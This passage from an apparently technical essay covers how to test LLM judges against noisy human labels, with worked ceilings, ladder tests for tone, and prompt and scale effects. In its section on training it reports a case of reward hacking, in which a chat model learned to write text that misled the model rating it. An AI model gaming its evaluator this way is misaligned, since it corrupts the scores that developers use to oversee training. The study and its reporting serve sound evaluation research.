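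Even a perfect judge won't score 100% against labels that contain mistakes. Suppose each annotator independently gives the right label 85% of the time. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens on 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of pairs. A perfect judge agrees with a single annotator on 85% of pairs. If a judge's true accuracy is a, it agrees with a single annotator at a rate of 0.15 + 0.7a, so a raw score of 78% corresponds to a true accuracy of 90%.

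Using the majority of several labels raises the ceiling.

| Labels per pair | Score of a perfect judge | Score of a judge as accurate as one annotator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 74.5% |
| 3 | 93.9% | 80.7% |
| 5 | 97.3% | 83.1% |

A developer won't know the annotators' accuracy but can estimate it from how often they agree. If two annotators agree on a share g of the pairs, the estimate is (1 + √(2g − 1))/2. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) lists human agreement of 66% on Chatbot Arena, which would put the ceiling on agreement with a single vote at about 78%. As with MT-Bench, the real ceiling is probably lower, because some pairs are more contested than others.

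Agreement with the judge and agreement between annotators also have to be measured the same way. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a judge agreed with individual annotators on 86.7% of responses, and annotators agreed with each other on 88.9%. These figures are comparable because both measure how often one verdict matches a single annotator's.

*Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026) instead divides a judge's κ with the majority of human votes (0.48) by the average κ between two people (0.724), and concludes that the judge reaches 67% of human agreement. This overstates the judge's relative agreement, because a majority is easier to match than one person. In the 85% example, a judge no better than a single annotator would have a κ of 0.61 with the majority of three, while two annotators would have a κ of 0.49 with each other, so the same division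 would put that judge at about 125% of human agreement.

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) compares judges with people more directly, by leaving out one annotator at a time and checking whether the judge or the missing annotator agrees better with the remaining annotators. The test needs at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items.

The original test works only if the same people label everything. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. It draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the judge's, and checks that agreement doesn't fall by more than a small allowance. Across 18 models and 20 datasets, models passed in 35% of combinations with one standard prompt and in 47% with the best prompt for each. Models that passed with 300 items often needed only about 100. On one dataset with known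 right answers, eight of the nine setups that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

A pass means little when people barely agree with each other. In simulations, random labels could pass when human agreement fell below 0.1, on a scale like that of κ. Omar and colleagues recommend a minimum of 0.2, and most of their datasets of preferences between generated outputs fell short of it. Questions about tone may be borderline, as the ratings of psychological grounding were, with a κ of 0.20. Before scoring any judge, a developer who finds agreement this low should reword the question or find out whether the annotators want different things.

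### A ladder of five versions

Test pairs may not reveal that a judge always prefers more of a quality, especially if most of them contrast too little with enough. To expose this fault, the developer can write a ladder for one prompt: five versions of a reply that state the same facts with increasing sympathy, from none to far too much. People mark the version they think is best, and the judge compares every pair of versions in both orders, making twenty comparisons in total.

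Suppose people like the third version best, then the second, fourth, first and fifth. The table shows how many of its four comparisons each version would win with each of three imaginary judges.

| Version | Judge that agrees with people | Judge that always wants more | Judge that rejects only the extremes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no sympathy) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
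| 5 (far too much) | 0 | 4 | 0.5 |

The judge that always picks the reply with more sympathy gets every comparison among the first three versions right and every comparison among the last three wrong. If a developer built the test by removing sympathy from good replies, this judge would score 100%, because the test would contain only comparisons of the first kind. The judge that rejects only the extremes could do well on pairs that contrast a moderate reply with an extreme one, but it would not help choose between ordinary replies.

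A judge could also pass by always choosing the middle version. To rule that out, the developer can show it the same five replies under a second prompt. If the replies explain how to delete a folder, the first prompt might come from the widow with the voice messages and the second from the programmer clearing out build files. The judge should choose a less sympathetic reply for the programmer. This test also controls for length, because sympathetic replies tend to be longer and a judge that simply favoured long replies would choose the same one both times.

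With 50 ladders and two prompts for each, the judge makes 2,000 comparisons, but three people need to make only 300 choices in total. Random guessing would pick the best version 20% of the time, and with 100 prompts the margin of error is at most ten points.

A model can draft the versions. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) used a model to expand a statement into seven versions, with the original in the middle, three less preferable versions below it and three more preferable ones above. This ordering assumes that more of a property is always better or always worse, so a developer who borrows the method to test sympathy has to ask for versions that range from too little to too much. Someone should also read the drafts to check that only the sympathy changes.

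### Pairs that divide people

A judge's confidence should fall when people want different things. Three labels per pair are too few to test this. If 90% of people prefer one response, three annotators are not unanimous 27% of the time. If people split evenly, all three agree 25% of the time. With ten labels, an evenly divided pair produces a vote of 9 to 1 or 10 to 0 only 2% of the time.

The developer can pick 50 pairs with nearly even votes and 50 with nearly unanimous ones, then sample 20 verdicts from the judge on each pair, ten with the responses in each order. The judge's confidence on a pair is the share of verdicts that go to the more frequent winner. A judge that guesses will average about 59%, because one response usually gets a few more verdicts by chance. If confidence averages 95% on the unanimous pairs and 94% on the divided ones, it doesn't reflect the disagreement in the votes.

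High confidence from one judge can be misleading. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, a judge gave the same verdict 86% of the time when asked again, but different judges agreed only 76% of the time. Adding a second judge built on another seed can expose, with little extra effort, some of the uncertainty that repeated sampling misses.

A developer can also use divided pairs to test the judge by telling it what one user wants, then stating the opposite wish and seeing whether the verdict changes. *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (2025) reports that Qwen3 models could follow a user's stated criterion in both directions, but were clearly less accurate when it went against what most people preferred. A developer should therefore score the two directions separately.

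### Prompts and rating scales

The result of any of these tests depends partly on how the developer words the judging prompt and which scale the judge uses. In October 2026, Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested ten general chat models with three prompt lengths and four rating scales. The models rated about 500 sentences for sentiment and about 500 for toxicity, and 10 to 15 people had rated each sentence. In a second task, the models decided whether each of 600 answers to difficult questions matched a reference answer.

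On average, the judges' ratings were off by only 0.11 points on a scale from 1 to 7. But changing the scale alone could shift a toxicity judge's average by up to 0.93 points. The scale from −3 to 3 caused most of the problems, probably because the judges read 0 as "neutral" rather than as the midpoint between harmless and very toxic. Finer scales, from 0 to 1 with decimals or from 0 to 100, reduced the error per sentence from 0.55 to 0.44. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) instead finds that judges match people most closely on a scale from 0 to 5, so the best scale seems to depend on the task.

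Longer prompts with examples made toxicity ratings more consistent with people's but hardly affected sentiment ratings. On the question-answering task, accuracy averaged 96.5% and barely changed with prompt length, but the share of errors in which the judge accepted a wrong answer fell from 81% with the shortest prompt to 52% with the longest. The choice of model affected the kind of error even more. On answers where most judges agreed, some models erred only by accepting wrong answers and others only by rejecting correct ones. For most answers, Vaugrante and Hagendorff treated the judges' agreement as the correct verdict, so the accuracy figure is probably too high.

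Rating a sentence's toxicity is much simpler than deciding how kind a reply should be. But design choices mattered more for toxicity than for sentiment, and people agreed less about toxicity, so judgments of tone may be at least as sensitive to those choices. A developer can apply the finding about mistakes by counting how many of a judge's errors on tone favour the warmer reply.

Asking a judge about several criteria at once can also change its verdicts. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, found that judges were less accurate in seven of eight settings when they assessed all the criteria in a rubric together rather than one at a time. The smaller of the two judges also became more likely to mark a criterion as met. The safest course is to choose the prompt, scale and number of criteria using one set of pairs, test the judge on another, and then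 use it without changing any of them.

### Agreement and what happens in training

A judge that agrees with people on a test set can still be a bad guide for training. Liu, Yu and colleagues tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (March 2026), using a large model, gpt-oss-120b, in place of people. The large model scored responses from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained smaller judges on those scores. They measured each judge's agreement with the large model on 738 new examples, then used the judges' scores to train chat models. The large model then rated the chat models.

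| Judge | Agreement on the test set | Large model's final rating of the chat models |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning learned from verdicts alone | 86.0 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning copied from the large model, then reinforced | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasoning copied from the large model, then reinforced | 89.3 | High |

Chat models trained with the judge that had the best agreement were poor, while those trained with a judge whose agreement was almost four points lower were highly rated. All the chat models earned nearly the maximum score from the judge used to train them, so those scores didn't distinguish the poor models from the good ones.

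The high ratings didn't mean that training had succeeded either. The researchers read one highly rated model's output and found that it had learned to write text that misled the large model. The same approach won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons on Arena-Hard with GPT-4.1 as the judge. No people rated the responses, so the study shows that agreement between models is a poor predictor of how training turns out, which may or may not be true of agreement with people.

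*R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) found a similar split on benchmarks that include human preferences. Two judges scored within a point of each other on all three benchmarks, yet a chat model improved when trained with one judge and collapsed when trained with the other. On HelpSteer3, the judge that led to the collapse gave a reason that didn't fit the reference explanation in 59% of its correct verdicts, compared with 40% for the other judge.

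In their example about tone, a user says that a presentation went terribly. The judge correctly prefers a consoling reply to a clinical one, but it does so because the consoling reply has bullet points. A model trained by this judge would learn to add bullet points.

Across the judges used to train chat models, accuracy correlated with the chat models' results at only 0.22 to 0.38, while the share of verdicts that were right for the right reason correlated at 0.92 to 0.96. These figures come from only a handful of judges, several of them the researchers' own, and Gemini 3 Pro both supplied the reference reasons and checked the judges against them. Still, reading a judge's reasons on 50 tone pairs that it got right takes an afternoon and could reveal a problem that its score can't show.

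Accuracy can also fail to show how finely a judge distinguishes responses. Zhang and colleagues compared ratings from 0 to 10 with true-or-false verdicts from the same judges. The stronger judge's ratings were less accurate than its true-or-false verdicts but produced better chat models in seven of eight comparisons, probably because fewer responses received equal scores.

Test scores do predict well how judges perform in some uses. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), judges that were better at telling whether an agent had completed its task on a phone also ranked agents more as people did, with a correlation of 0.90. Training a model on a judge's scores, unlike ranking existing agents, pushes the model toward the judge's mistakes.

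A developer who plans such training should therefore repeat the test during training. At intervals, people can compare about 100 responses from the tuned model with responses from the original. The developer can stop training when the judge's scores keep rising but people's preference for the tuned model doesn't.

### When other labels are better

Human labels are themselves noisy and biased. A majority vote can reduce the noise. If five annotators are each right on 85% of pairs and err independently, their majority is right on 97%. But more votes don't remove a bias that most people share. Suppose that on one pair in five, most people prefer the wrong response because it is longer. A perfect judge then scores 80% against the majority, while a judge that shares the bias but is otherwise perfect scores 100%.

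This seems to happen with medical answers. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) reports that the answers people preferred tended to be longer and to do worse on qualities critical to safety. Clinicians therefore need to label medical answers for caution, even if patients are better judges of whether an explanation is clear or kind. Tan and colleagues make the same case for hard factual questions, replacing crowd votes with a program that checks the answer.

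Calderon and colleagues offer a version of their test that needs only one expert. One expert's labels can't show how often experts disagree, so a second expert should label at least some of the pairs. Experts' time may limit the test to about 100 pairs, which is enough to identify a judge that does no better than chance but not to tell which of two good judges is better.

For some qualities, even experts can only predict what will help, so the label has to come from the outcome, as it did for the mnemonics. Outcomes are noisy labels too. Suppose one explanation leads 60% of users to solve their problem and another leads 50%. If the developer shows each to one user and exactly one of them succeeds, that user will have seen the better explanation only 60% of the time, so a perfect judge would also score 60%. With 100 users for each explanation, the better one helps more users about 92% of the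 time.
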